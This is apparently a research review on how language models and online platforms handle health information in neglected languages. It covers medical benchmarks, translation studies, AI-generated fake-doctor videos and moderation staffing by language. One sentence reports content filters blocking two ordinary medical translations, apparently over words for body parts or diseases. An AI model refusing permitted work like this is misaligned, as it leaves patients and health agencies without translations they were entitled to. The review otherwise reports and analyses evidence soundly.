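Open questions are closer to what a patient would ask. Ten of the models answered them, and the table below shows how often their answers scored below 3 out of 5.

| Language | Answers scoring below 3 |
|---|---|
| English | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese | 17.4% |
| Thai | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 59.7% |

Eight of the ten models were downloadable, so these averages mostly reflect their performance. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher in Swahili and Zulu than in English.

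Many of the poor answers were badly written. In Zulu, 64.2% of answers had problems with medical terms, 52.7% had major problems with fluency, and 30.9% were in the wrong language or mixed languages in a confusing way. The judge gave 22.5% a low safety score, which means that following the answer could cause at least moderate harm. A Zulu speaker is therefore more likely to get an answer that is hard to understand than one that is dangerous, and readers can at least tell that something is wrong when the text is garbled.

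GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and it may favour those from GPT-5.4, which belongs to the same family. HealMed compares the judge's scores with those of medical experts on 45 answers each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The two agreed closely in Thai, but in Japanese the judge's scores were on average 0.76 points lower than the experts'. Nobody made this comparison in Swahili or Zulu, the two languages with the worst results, so the judge may be too harsh or too lenient there. The accuracy scores don't depend on a judge and show much the same pattern, so the gap between languages is probably real.

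### Machine-translated tests

Most multilingual medical tests are translations, and few have had every item checked by experts. Poor translation can distort comparisons between languages in either direction. A mistranslated term may make a question impossible to answer, so the model loses marks for the translator's mistake. A very literal translation may make a question easier, because it keeps English phrasing that the model knows well. Neither problem affects the English version if the test was written in English.

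HealMed tested the models on both the unreviewed translations and the versions reviewed by experts. The experts had changed only about 1% of the words in Zulu, but accuracy shifted, sometimes up and sometimes down, by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu, 4.9 in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and less in the other languages. Some of this is probably chance, because each model answered each question only once, with some randomness in its replies, and four of the six sets had just 75 questions.

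Still, these shifts are about as large as the gap between language groups for the leading models. A machine-translated test can show that Qwen2.5 is poor in Zulu, but it cannot reliably show whether GPT-5.4 is slightly worse in Swahili than in English.

Translation also affected the open questions, where scores were lower on the reviewed version in 18 of the 24 combinations of language and question set. *HealMed* suggests that the judge may be better suited to the literal wording of machine translations. If so, unreviewed tests may overstate how well models answer questions phrased naturally by a native speaker.

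### Yoruba and Wolof

Some languages have much larger gaps than Swahili or Zulu. For *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built GlobMed, a dataset of over 800,000 medical items in 20 languages. They class seven of these languages as low-resource: Bengali, Malay, Swahili, Urdu, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They tested 56 models in 12 of the 20 languages, including the four African ones, and ran every test five times.

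The items are machine translations, drafted by a language model and then criticised and corrected in further passes. Experts rated samples in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Wolof or Zulu. HealMed's translations for every language except Thai began as GlobMed items.

Each item in one test set has two statements and three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. On it, GPT-5 scored 86% in English, 80% in Swahili, 66% in Zulu, 54% in Yoruba and 43% in Wolof, a major language of Senegal. An average for low-resource languages would hide the difference between Swahili, where the model is usable, and Wolof, where it does little better than guessing. The best downloadable model overall, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, matched GPT-5 in English and Zulu but scored 25% in Wolof.

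GPT-5 scored 66% in Zulu on GlobMed, and GPT-5.4 scored 79% on HealMed items from the same source. Most of this increase may come from differences between the tests rather than better models, because o4-mini, which both studies tested in Zulu, scored 68% on GlobMed and 79% on HealMed.

Yang and colleagues suggest several causes for the gaps. Models are trained on little text in these languages, and even less medical text. They also split words into fragments, and a splitting system designed around other languages may break Wolof or Yoruba words into more pieces, which could make them harder to learn.

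Suitable training can greatly improve small models. Yang and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on GlobMed data. On the same two-statement set, its score rose from 31% to 70% in Zulu and from 15% to 58% in Wolof, higher than GPT-5 in both languages. The training and test items came from the same sources, so the model may partly have learned the format of the test. The team did not test its models on open questions, and it cannot release them because of restrictions on some of the clinical data.

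Yang and colleagues also tested two models in six languages on 30 open questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test of health advice. Both models scored lowest in English. However, GPT-5.5 graded the English answers and medical experts graded all the others, so the scores do not show that the models gave better advice in languages such as Swahili.

### When a different answer is not a wrong answer

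HealMed and GlobMed keep the original answer key when they translate a question, which assumes that the correct answer is the same in every language. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, question that assumption because national guidelines can differ even when they are based on the same evidence. For osteoporosis, US guidelines combine a bone scan with a risk calculator that uses about ten factors, while the calculator in German-speaking countries uses more than 50. A model could therefore correctly give different advice in English and German.

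Marking answers against another country's rules can penalise good advice. Bui and colleagues describe a study by Dey and colleagues of a chatbot that advises Indian women on sexual and reproductive health in local languages. Its dietary advice lost marks under HealthBench's criteria because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and its breastfeeding advice lost marks for not mentioning US federal law.

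Other differences between languages are harder to defend. Bui and colleagues cite work by Xu and Hu, who found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated the severity of depression in Chinese compared with English, even though the language of a description does not change how severe a patient's depression is.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model's medical answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to the culture of each language. Medical professionals were divided, with 65% in Germany and 43% in the United States wanting the same answer in every language. At least three quarters of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. The survey offered only these two positions, so it cannot show which kinds of answer respondents thought should vary. Bui and colleagues found no study of which approach leads patients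 to make better decisions.

Adapting answers to the language of the question also has a practical problem, because language doesn't reliably show where someone lives. A question in Spanish might come from Madrid or rural Mexico. A question in Hausa might come from Nigeria or Niger, and the two countries may offer the same vaccine at different ages.

False health claims are often easier to judge than treatment advice, because the right advice can vary by country. The HPV vaccine does not cause infertility anywhere, but the age at which girls are offered it differs between countries. A misinformation test can use claims that are false everywhere, or it can mark answers against local guidelines, as Gabriel and colleagues did in Hausa.

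### Incomplete answers

An answer can be accurate and still leave out what a person needs to know. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such omissions depend on how people phrase a question. They rewrote 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial styles, and with signs of high or low health literacy. The high-literacy versions used correct medical terms and a clear structure, while the low-literacy versions expressed the same need in vaguer, less technical language. Different openings and framings brought the total to 4,320 prompts.

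All five models answered the questions, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. An LLM judge then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how much important information it left out, with higher scores for worse omissions. Signs of low health literacy raised the score for every model, by 0.117 points on average. Colloquial phrasing on its own made almost no difference. Chinese answers were generally more complete than English ones, except those from Llama 3.3.

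Health literacy had a small effect. Llama 3.3's average score was 0.6 to 0.8 points worse than the other four models', so the choice of model mattered much more than the wording. In a separate test, Med42, a small medical model, gave severely incomplete answers to 45% of the Chinese prompts and 24% of the English ones.

Neither English nor Chinese is a neglected language, so *MIRA* is only indirect evidence. If the same effect occurs in Hausa or Zulu, it could add to the other disadvantages. People who have found little health information in their own language are presumably less likely to know the medical terms that prompt a fuller answer. Xu and colleagues tried to correct the problem by instructing the models to give everyone the same medical content. This reduced omissions in four of the models but increased them in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

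### Translating health documents

Health agencies can also use models to translate advice that doctors have already checked. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, 2026) had four leading models from late 2025 translate 22 documents about vaccines and cancer from English into eight languages, including two low-resource ones, Tagalog and Haitian Creole. The models completed 702 of the 704 translations. Content filters blocked the other two, probably because of words for body parts or diseases.

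Each model then translated its own translations back into English without access to the original, and software scored how similar the two English versions were in meaning, from 0 to 1. The average score was about 0.95 for both high-resource and low-resource languages. Scores hardly changed when a different model did the back-translation, so the result does not seem to depend on a model decoding its own errors.

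These results are encouraging, particularly for Haitian Creole, given the errors that the earlier study of discharge instructions found. But that study looked for dangerous errors, while Anyaegbuna and colleagues used only automatic scores, which they warn can miss a translation that turns "do not take" into "take". Back-translation may also hide problems, because a capable model can often guess the meaning of a clumsy sentence that a patient might not understand.

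Other results in the study are less reassuring. When the team compared the models' translations with professional ones, the high-resource languages scored better (0.879 against 0.837 on a different automatic measure). The vaccine documents lost more meaning in back-translation than the cancer documents, with average scores of 0.919 and 0.984. The Tagalog translations kept 68% of the English medical terms. Keeping English terms is common in medical Tagalog, but the scores do not measure whether a particular patient would understand them.

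Results from two languages are also weak evidence about the rest. Bansal and colleagues found that translation into Hausa and Dinka was much weaker, although they used a different measure.

### Leading models and the models people use

The evidence that better models are already solving the problem depends heavily on Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 lost less than two points of accuracy in Swahili and about six in Zulu, and the quality of its open answers did not fall in either language. GPT-5.6 Luna's results in AfriGuard suggest similar progress on safety. None of the studies in this section measured the accuracy of a 2026 model in Yoruba or Wolof, where GPT-5 still scored far lower than in English.

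The other possibility is that the gap persists for people who use weaker models, perhaps through a free service, a small model on a laptop or an assistant in a messaging app. None of these studies measured which models speakers of neglected languages use, so their averages cannot show what a typical speaker experiences. Usage figures by language and model would help more here than another test of medical knowledge.

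Whether a model is free to download is only a rough guide to its quality. gpt-oss-120B, which is free to download, averaged 75% across GlobMed's tests, just behind GPT-5 at 76%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Xu and colleagues count among the open models, left out the least information in *MIRA*. However, models of this size need expensive hardware to run.

The weakest results come mainly from small and older models. These are the easiest to run without a good internet connection, which is partly why Yang and colleagues chose small models for their own training. The small models that Gabriel and colleagues tested in Hausa also did badly.

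There is strong evidence that small models still answer health questions less accurately in some languages than in others, but the evidence that leading models have closed this gap covers only a few languages. A Swahili speaker using a leading model may be served nearly as well as an English speaker, while a Zulu speaker using a small model will often get a useless answer.

### Real questions, dialects and speech

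Exam questions describe the symptoms clearly and include the correct answer among the options. A worried parent may leave out important details or assume a rumour is true, for example by asking how long the infertility from a vaccine lasts. A good answer would first have to correct the false assumption. HealMed draws on nine existing datasets, none of which focuses on rumours.

HealMed's 200 questions from the public are real, but people sent them to an American library in English, so translating them into Zulu does not show what Zulu speakers ask. The test also stops after one answer, whereas a patient might ask for an explanation or add a symptom. Xu and colleagues checked their results against models' responses to 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Models that left out more in their main test also tended to leave out more in response to the posts. This supports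 using artificial questions to rank models, but only in English and Chinese.

Tests also tend to use one standard form of a language. Anyaegbuna and colleagues treated Arabic as a single language, although most Arabic-speaking patients in the United States speak a regional dialect such as Egyptian or Moroccan. They warn that good results in standard Arabic may not carry over to these dialects.

Many people also switch between languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. HealMed counts this as a fault when it makes an answer hard to follow, but allows medical terms that speakers normally borrow from English. The two cases are difficult to tell apart. A Thai doctor told the HealMed team that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation and are clearer in English, but a patient might find the same terms baffling. Apart from borrowed terms, each question is in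 a single language, so the results do not show how well a model would understand someone who mixes Swahili and English freely.

All of these tests use text. If someone asks a question aloud, software must first recognise the words, and it may do this badly in a language with few recordings to learn from. Any mistake changes the question the model receives. Scores on written questions therefore probably overstate how well models serve people who prefer to speak or cannot read.

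## Investigations of AI-generated health content on social media

Journalists, fact-checkers and a few public bodies have searched YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook for AI-generated health content. They mostly report finding videos of doctors who do not exist, or of real doctors appearing to endorse products they have no connection to. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, dates the first reports to March 2025.

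### Invented and impersonated doctors

Athni (2026), in *Classifying Physician Deepfakes*, calls this kind of deception a physician deepfake. Baydili and colleagues distinguish between impersonating a real clinician, which exploits the trust that clinician has earned, and inventing a doctor, which requires creating the appearance of expertise from scratch.

Full Fact's *Revealed* describes impersonations of British academics and doctors, some of them promoting supplements from the company Wellness Nest. A French newspaper found similar fakes of well-known French people, linked to the same company. In the United States, Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reports that CNN medical correspondent Sanjay Gupta said fakes of him promoting products such as an Alzheimer's cure had fooled some of his acquaintances.

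Indicator's *AI generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* describes "Dr. Valentine", an avatar in surgical scrubs who has more than 1.3 million followers and is probably the best-known invented doctor. Some invented experts are not doctors. The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, features a synthetic Amish woman who has over 300,000 Instagram followers and recommends a drink mix for removing "industrial waste" from the liver.

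A monitor is more likely to hear about an impersonation than about an invented doctor, because the real doctor can complain. An invented doctor such as Dr. Valentine comes to light only if a viewer, journalist or fact-checker becomes suspicious. Even impersonations probably go under-reported. A representative of the American Medical Association told Axios that embarrassment keeps some cases quiet.

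### Searches for fake doctors

The search that covered the most languages is *YouTube’s fake doctors* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. The team listed channels that use AI to spread health content, then used a scraping tool to record each channel's description, country, creation date, subscribers and posts, with a separate file for each language. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) covers Facebook accounts in English and Spanish. The organisation also counted Instagram accounts with Meta's blue verification badge, according to *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻).

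In the largest investigation of paid advertising, Indicator and six other newsrooms traced ads on Meta's platforms to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company that sells diet and health apps. They combined the ads with company records, interviews and tests of the apps. Silverman (2026) describes the investigation in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, and Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* gives more figures.

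| Investigation | Where it looked | What it found | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maldita.es, July 2026 | YouTube, 33 languages | 1,046 channels with AI doctors, over 96,400 videos | 23.7 million subscribers, 1.84 billion views |
| Maldita.es, September 2026 | Facebook, English and Spanish | 232 accounts giving supposed health advice | 81.5 million followers |
| Maldita.es, reported by 澎湃新闻, July 2026 | Instagram, verified accounts | 25 AI-generated health advisers | Over 5 million followers, 389 million views |
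| Indicator, January 2026 | Five social networks | Over two dozen accounts with synthetic health professionals | Over 8.5 million followers |
| Indicator and six partners, December 2026 | Over 30,000 Meta ads | Over 70 fake doctors and health experts | Shown 443 million times in the EU |

These audience figures measure different things, and both can count one person repeatedly, since someone may follow several accounts and Meta may show the same person an ad many times. The categories also cover more than AI-generated doctors. Of the 232 Facebook accounts, about 84 published videos with AI doctors, and 37 presented themselves as doctors. In the Kilo ads, an invented endocrinologist called Elizabeth Hartman had at least 40 different faces. Many were AI-generated, stock or unverifiable pictures, so the total for fake doctors includes more than AI-generated ones.

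Investigators often have to judge by eye whether a video is synthetic. For one Facebook video, Maldita.es had firmer evidence, because Google's Gemini detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. A video made with another company's tools would not carry that watermark.

Most of the reported claims are about cures. All 29 of the Spanish-language doctor accounts on Facebook spread misinformation about illnesses, and 41% made unsupported claims about cancer. One claim was that the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines causes "turbo cancers", but attacks on vaccines are much rarer in these reports than claims about miracle foods and supplements.

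A false health claim may appear only in a video's thumbnail, the small picture that advertises it. On a channel run by a "Dr Richard Ben", one thumbnail promised that cancer would disappear within 24 hours, but the video discussed daily habits for preventing cancer after the age of 50. The video gained more than 430,000 views in under three months. Software that checked only the transcript would miss the promise, so a monitor also needs to read text inside images in every language it covers.

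### Samples of popular videos

None of these totals shows what share of health content is AI-generated, but a count in South Korea comes closer. The Korea Health Promotion Institute, a public body, examined the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos on older people's health posted in April 2026. 김 (2026), in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?*, reports that 42 of them used AI and that 24 of those featured fake doctors or other fake experts. Only six of the 100 featured a real expert.

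In Britain, the marketing agency Hallam found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos on TikTok, and in 84% of those returned by searches for "health tips", according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. Hallam took the 50 most popular videos for each of several search terms, 1,198 in all, but these also covered subjects such as personal finance, so the health figures are based on fewer videos. IT之家's *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026) reports that TikTok objected that the study came from an agency with commercial interests and that the results did not reflect the platform.

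The two results are similar, and they suggest that AI-generated videos are common among the health videos that reach the most people, at least in Korean and English. Neither result measures the rate of misinformation, because a video can use AI and be accurate. The most popular videos may also differ from the rest.

The Korean count also led Google to review 100 videos from 51 channels, after the legislator Park Yong-gap raised the problem. Google closed ten channels and deleted the 31 videos on them, added missing AI labels to 13 videos and stopped ten others from earning money. In Brazil, Google removed 46 YouTube channels with AI doctors after a notice from the federal attorney general's office, according to *Google remove 46 canais do YouTube* (Monteiro de Barros, 2026).

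Ordinary complaints may achieve less than official pressure. For *100% of cancer will disappear in 24 hours* (2026), Maldita.es reported 20 videos through YouTube's website, each from a different channel that promised to cure cancer. All 20 were still online 72 hours later. Maldita.es also used outside tools to estimate that 45% of the channels received a share of YouTube's advertising revenue. Three days is a short test, but if official pressure does work better, speakers of a language whose governments never contact Google are at a disadvantage.

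### How people make and translate the videos

A seller can ask a language model for a script, generate a presenter with an image or video model, and have a speech model read the script aloud. Another model matches the presenter's lips to the sound. Longer videos take more work because video models usually produce short clips. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026), which used AI presenters to correct false beliefs in India, needed 93 clips joined together for one video.

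*У вашего доктора может не быть ни диплома, ни тела* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment in which a Guardian journalist without special technical skills spent one working day and less than £100 building an online supplement shop and 12 AI characters to advertise it. She never opened the shop.

A New York Times investigation in July 2026 found such advertising on a much larger scale. Reporters reviewed hundreds of ads in which synthetic doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoted supplements to Americans. Many promised medical miracles, and the ads appeared to target older women, according to the newspaper's summary in beSpacific's *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed*. Hindustan Times' *Those 'doctors and wellness influencers' on your social media feed* (2026) cites the investigation's figures of 1,200 fake videos a day at $10 each.

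A court case may reveal more about who orders these videos. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory* reports that the supplement company Humann has sued a competitor, Ambrosia Brands, over hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and ads that feature AI-generated doctors. Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced the creation of this content to sell Rosabella supplements.

The person behind a video may simply have asked a language model for a convincing script, without knowing which of its claims are false. An article from McGill University describes dozens of YouTube channels for older people that resemble one called Senior Secrets, which has over 17 million views. Videos of this kind cite nonexistent scientific papers, which a language model probably invented.

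To translate a video, the seller needs only a translated script, a new soundtrack and new lip movements. The presenter, setting and shop can stay the same, so a translation should cost less than the original video. Some evidence fits this kind of reuse. Maldita.es found much the same medical disclaimer on channels in Korean, Spanish, Filipino, Dutch, Indonesian and English, although separate channel owners could have copied it from each other. The invented Dr Hartman also appeared in more than one language. Maldita.es' *Médicos falsos, apps de "bienestar" y un negocio millonario* (2026) reports that thousands of ads in Spain quoted her or another fake endocrinologist.

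Voice cloning also allows impersonations to be translated. A cloning model learns a voice from a recording and can then read new text in it, sometimes in a language the real person does not speak. An invented doctor can have any synthetic voice, so no cloning is needed. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners took a clone for the real person's voice about 80% of the time and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

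AI tools are weaker in some languages. Machine translation into Hausa, for example, is of borderline quality. This hinders a health ministry more than a seller, because a ministry cannot publish advice with the wrong dose, while a seller can use a clumsy or inaccurate script as long as some viewers buy the product.

### Languages with few reported cases

The best-documented case in Kenya comes from one viewer, Ummie Muturi, whose analysis appears in allAfrica's *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2026). She came across a TikTok video of a doctor recommending herbal supplements for polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal condition. The doctor moved unnaturally, and the panellists beside him sat still. Other viewers were asking questions or expressing relief, and the account's owner directed them to a page where they could pay. Muturi posted that the video was AI-generated, but the owner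 deleted her warning and apparently blocked her.

Muturi argues that such doctors appeal to Kenyans who cannot afford good care and distrust the medical profession. Her account shows that the format reaches Kenya, but not how common it is there. The case became public because the viewer happened to be a writer who recognised the signs.

Case reports generally depend heavily on who is looking. Of the 37 doctor accounts that Maldita.es found on Facebook, 29 were in Spanish and eight in English. English speakers are an obvious market for this content, so the difference probably reflects a Spanish organisation's search rather than a shortage of fake doctors in English. A language with no fact-checkers would seem to have no fake doctors. Danish has only about six million speakers, but it has a national press, and the newspaper B.T. warned its readers about AI doctors on YouTube in August 2026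 (Hartung, 2026, *Advarer om falske læger på YouTube*).

Investigations also depend on the data that platforms publish. The count of 443 million showings of the Kilo ads covers only the EU. Former employees told Silverman that the United States was the company's main market, but Meta publishes no comparable figures for ads there. Reporters who relied on the EU count alone would have missed what was probably the largest audience.

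Maldita.es' YouTube search is the best available test of whether few reported cases in a language mean little content. Spanish, English and Portuguese featured in only 45.7% of the channels it found. More than 560 channels were in the other 30 languages, which usually receive less attention.

That result does not show whether fake doctors appear in the most neglected languages. The text of the article names eight of the 33 languages, including Indonesian and Filipino, which is based on Tagalog, a low-resource language. None of the eight is an African or South Asian language, so the article is not evidence for or against the presence of fake doctors in Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Hindi, Urdu or Bangla.

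There may actually be less of this content in some of these languages. Most of the videos are made to sell something or earn advertising revenue, and sellers have reason to prefer viewers who can pay online. Mexico, the United States, Brazil and Spain account for 303 of the 717 YouTube channels with a known location. But this argument applies only to commercial content. The people who recorded Hausa voice messages against the HPV vaccine were not selling supplements, so a search for fake doctors would tell us little about how often AI produces vaccine rumours.

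Repeating the Korean count in other languages would give a better answer. Native speakers could review the 100 most-viewed videos on vaccination in Hausa or Bangla and record how many use AI and how many make false claims. This method would cover only public platforms, not WhatsApp.

### Reach, belief and harm

Baydili and colleagues treat the spread of a false claim, belief in it, changes in behaviour and clinical harm as separate outcomes, because evidence of one does not establish the next. Investigations of social media mostly measure spread.

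Comments under the videos provide some evidence that viewers believe them. Maldita.es found 4,275 comments under the 20 cancer videos it examined, many from desperate patients or their relatives, and almost all commenters seemed to think they were addressing a real doctor. The videos had 1.7 million views, or about 400 for every comment, so the commenters may not be typical viewers. Comments can also give a false impression of agreement. The owner of the Kenyan account deleted warnings, and the Kilo investigation found fake customer reviews and Reddit posts.

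Individual cases are more vivid but harder to generalise from. One person told Indicator that a relative trusted Dr. Valentine's advice on hydrogen peroxide over theirs because he was a doctor and they were not. eMarketer's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* cites a case from the New York Times investigation, of an older woman with an autoimmune condition who bought a supplement called Rosabella Moringa. A synthetic Spanish-language health adviser gave tips that included putting onion slices on the feet, and some users commented on her posts that they had already tried her remedies, according to 澎湃新闻.

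Experiments measure belief more directly, but they did not use these videos. Baydili and colleagues cite a study by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged short, tweet-style messages. The participants rated false messages from GPT-3, an early language model, as true more often than false messages written by people. Another experiment, by Loomba and colleagues, found that seeing online misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines could reduce people's intention to get vaccinated. It did not test whether AI-generated misinformation has as large an effect.

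The closest evidence on synthetic presenters comes from the Indian project, which randomly assigned 434 women with low literacy to watch one of two AI presenters giving accurate health information, or to a control group that saw no video. Over a month, the videos reduced belief in misinformation. AI video can therefore influence people whom written advice reaches poorly. The researchers did not test false claims, and because no group watched a human presenter, they could not separate the effect of the AI presenter from that of the information.

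Evidence of clinical harm is much weaker. According to IT之家, the national medical director of England's health service said that many clinicians report patients who are anxious and confused because of false advice online, but these reports do not show how many patients were injured. Baydili and colleagues found very little evidence linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. Such harm would be hard to detect even if it were common. If a patient stops taking a medicine after watching a video, the medical record is unlikely to mention the video unless somebody asks.

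## Platform records and interviews about moderation by language

Google removed AI doctors from YouTube in South Korea and Brazil after officials intervened. Without such pressure, a platform's response to a false health claim depends on whether its software and staff can understand the language. Companies keep most details of their moderation confidential. The main exception is in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish moderation reports with some figures for each language. Elsewhere, the evidence comes mainly from interviews with users, moderators and engineers. Most of this evidence concerns hate speech, harassment or misinformation in general, so applying it to health claims requires some inference.

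### Moderator numbers by language

For *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), Tonneau and colleagues collected the moderator counts that platforms reported between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. YouTube, TikTok and Meta had moderators for nearly every official EU language, but X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had none for several. The table shows how many people this affected, using percentages from The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*.

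| Platform | EU users with no moderator for their national language | Share of the platform's EU users |
|---|---|---|
| X | 16 million | 14% |
| LinkedIn | 8 million | 16% |
| Snapchat | 7 million | 7% |

These figures count users by country, but many people post in a second language. On X, the official language without a moderator accounted for only 31% of tweets on average in the affected countries. Some of the 16 million may therefore post mostly in English, which X moderates.

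A language can also have moderators but too few. To measure this, the team divided the number of moderators for each language by the amount of content in it and compared the result with the ratio for English. They could do this only for X, using 375 million tweets from a single day, and YouTube, using a random sample of about 26,000 videos.

X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English. Arabic and Spanish had about 7% of that, or roughly two per million, and Portuguese had 9%. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, although there were 78 times as many posts in Italian. On YouTube, most EU languages had more moderators than English relative to their content, but Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of the English ratio. Spanish is among the world's seven best-resourced languages, so a shortage of digital text cannot explain its low moderator ratios.

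The ratio is a rough measure. It uses English as a yardstick, but nobody knows whether 27 moderators per million posts is enough. It does not account for how much harmful content each language has or how many posts a moderator can review in a day. The tweets appear to date from September 2022, about a year before the first moderator counts and shortly before Elon Musk bought the company, so the mix of languages may have changed.

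### Accuracy figures and removal counts

Counts of human moderators exclude software, which makes most of the moderation decisions on some platforms, including TikTok. For reports on the second half of 2025 onwards, the EU introduced a common template for platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in all 24 official EU languages. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first reports from eight platforms. The last column of the table gives overall recall, the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches.

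| Platform | Accuracy figures given by | EU languages covered | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Language | 24 | 52% |
| Instagram | Language | 24 | 73% |
| LinkedIn | Language | 22 | 87% |
| X | Language | 7 | 99% |
| TikTok | Country | – | 94% |
| Snapchat | Country | – | 95% |
| YouTube (users' content) | Country | – | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | Neither | – | 93% |

LinkedIn's entry is uncertain because another passage of the same study lists it among the platforms that reported by country. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content.

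The companies calculate recall themselves, probably in different ways. YouTube's figure was almost zero for users' content and almost 100% for advertisements, a gap too wide for differences in detection alone to explain. X reported that its automated systems were nearly perfect, yet it labelled almost none of its individual moderation decisions as automated. These figures therefore cannot show which platform moderates best. They also combine all kinds of violation, so they do not measure how well any system detects false health claims.

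The EU also keeps a public database of individual moderation decisions. It could show what platforms remove in each language, but *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that the language field was optional. Of the large platforms, only Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com filled it in, and none is a social network.

The largest gap in the records is geographical. EU reports do not have to cover Hausa, Swahili, Urdu or Bengali, and most platforms gave moderator numbers only for EU languages. Some companies publish figures for individual countries outside the EU. *TikTok's content crackdown in Kenya* (Nyachiro, 2026) reports that TikTok removed 884,591 videos in Kenya between January and March 2026, nearly twice as many as in the same months of 2025. TikTok's automated systems detected 99.7% of the videos removed in 2026 before anyone complained.

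The 99.7% is a share of the videos that TikTok removed, so it leaves out harmful videos that TikTok never noticed. TikTok could miss every false claim in Luo, a major Kenyan language, and still report the same percentage. The total also does not show how many of the removed videos were in Swahili, English or any other language, or whether TikTok was right to remove them.

### Staffing and actual removals

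The best audit, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), found no link between the language of hateful tweets and their removal, although platforms might be expected to remove less harmful content in languages with fewer moderators. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared. Hateful tweets are rare, so the test could have detected only a large difference between languages. Still, Twitter may have moderated hate speech about equally badly in all eight.

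Besides auditing what Twitter did, the same team simulated what its moderators could have achieved if software had ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and the moderators had reviewed the highest-ranked ones. With the reported number of moderators, English, French and German users would have seen meaningfully less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets would have remained effectively unmoderated.

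Software could not moderate hateful tweets alone in any language, because it either missed many of them or flagged too many harmless ones. It did particularly badly in non-European languages. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that it ranked as most suspicious. Human reviewers could therefore use the ranking to choose which tweets to check, but it is little help in a language without reviewers.

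These results apply only partly to health claims. A reviewer can often recognise hate from the wording of a post, but a claim that a vaccine causes infertility may contain no abusive words, so someone has to know that it is false. But the same false health claims keep returning, so a platform could check a claim once and then search for new versions of it.

The speaker's motive may also matter. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while hateful tweets were barely more likely to. If other platforms have similar priorities, an AI doctor selling a fake cure may be caught by rules against fraud, while a voice recording that spreads a vaccine rumour without selling anything is not.

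### Users in four languages

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, ran the largest interview project on moderation in low-resource languages. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the project's results for Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua, a group of Indigenous Andean languages. The team interviewed moderators, users and company representatives, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

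| Language | Countries surveyed | Users who reported having content removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 58% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 42% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 41% |
| Swahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 22% |

More than 70% of respondents in each language were worried about misinformation, but the survey did not ask about health misinformation separately. Frequent users are not typical of all speakers, and they can only guess why a post disappeared. Many of the removals they described involved politics or the war in Gaza.

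Moderation can be poor even where few posts are removed. Swahili users reported the fewest removals, but over three quarters of them were worried about misleading content. Several Quechua speakers said they could avoid moderation by posting in Quechua instead of Spanish. Someone promoting a false cure could presumably do the same.

In *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), about 46% of the Swahili users who had reported something said that the platform acted on it. One Tanzanian user repeatedly reported a Facebook account that was impersonating a relative, and nothing happened for a month. The user then emailed an acquaintance at Meta, and the account was gone within two hours. A doctor who doesn't know anyone at the company might have the same trouble getting a fake video that shows their face removed.

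### Three approaches to moderating Swahili

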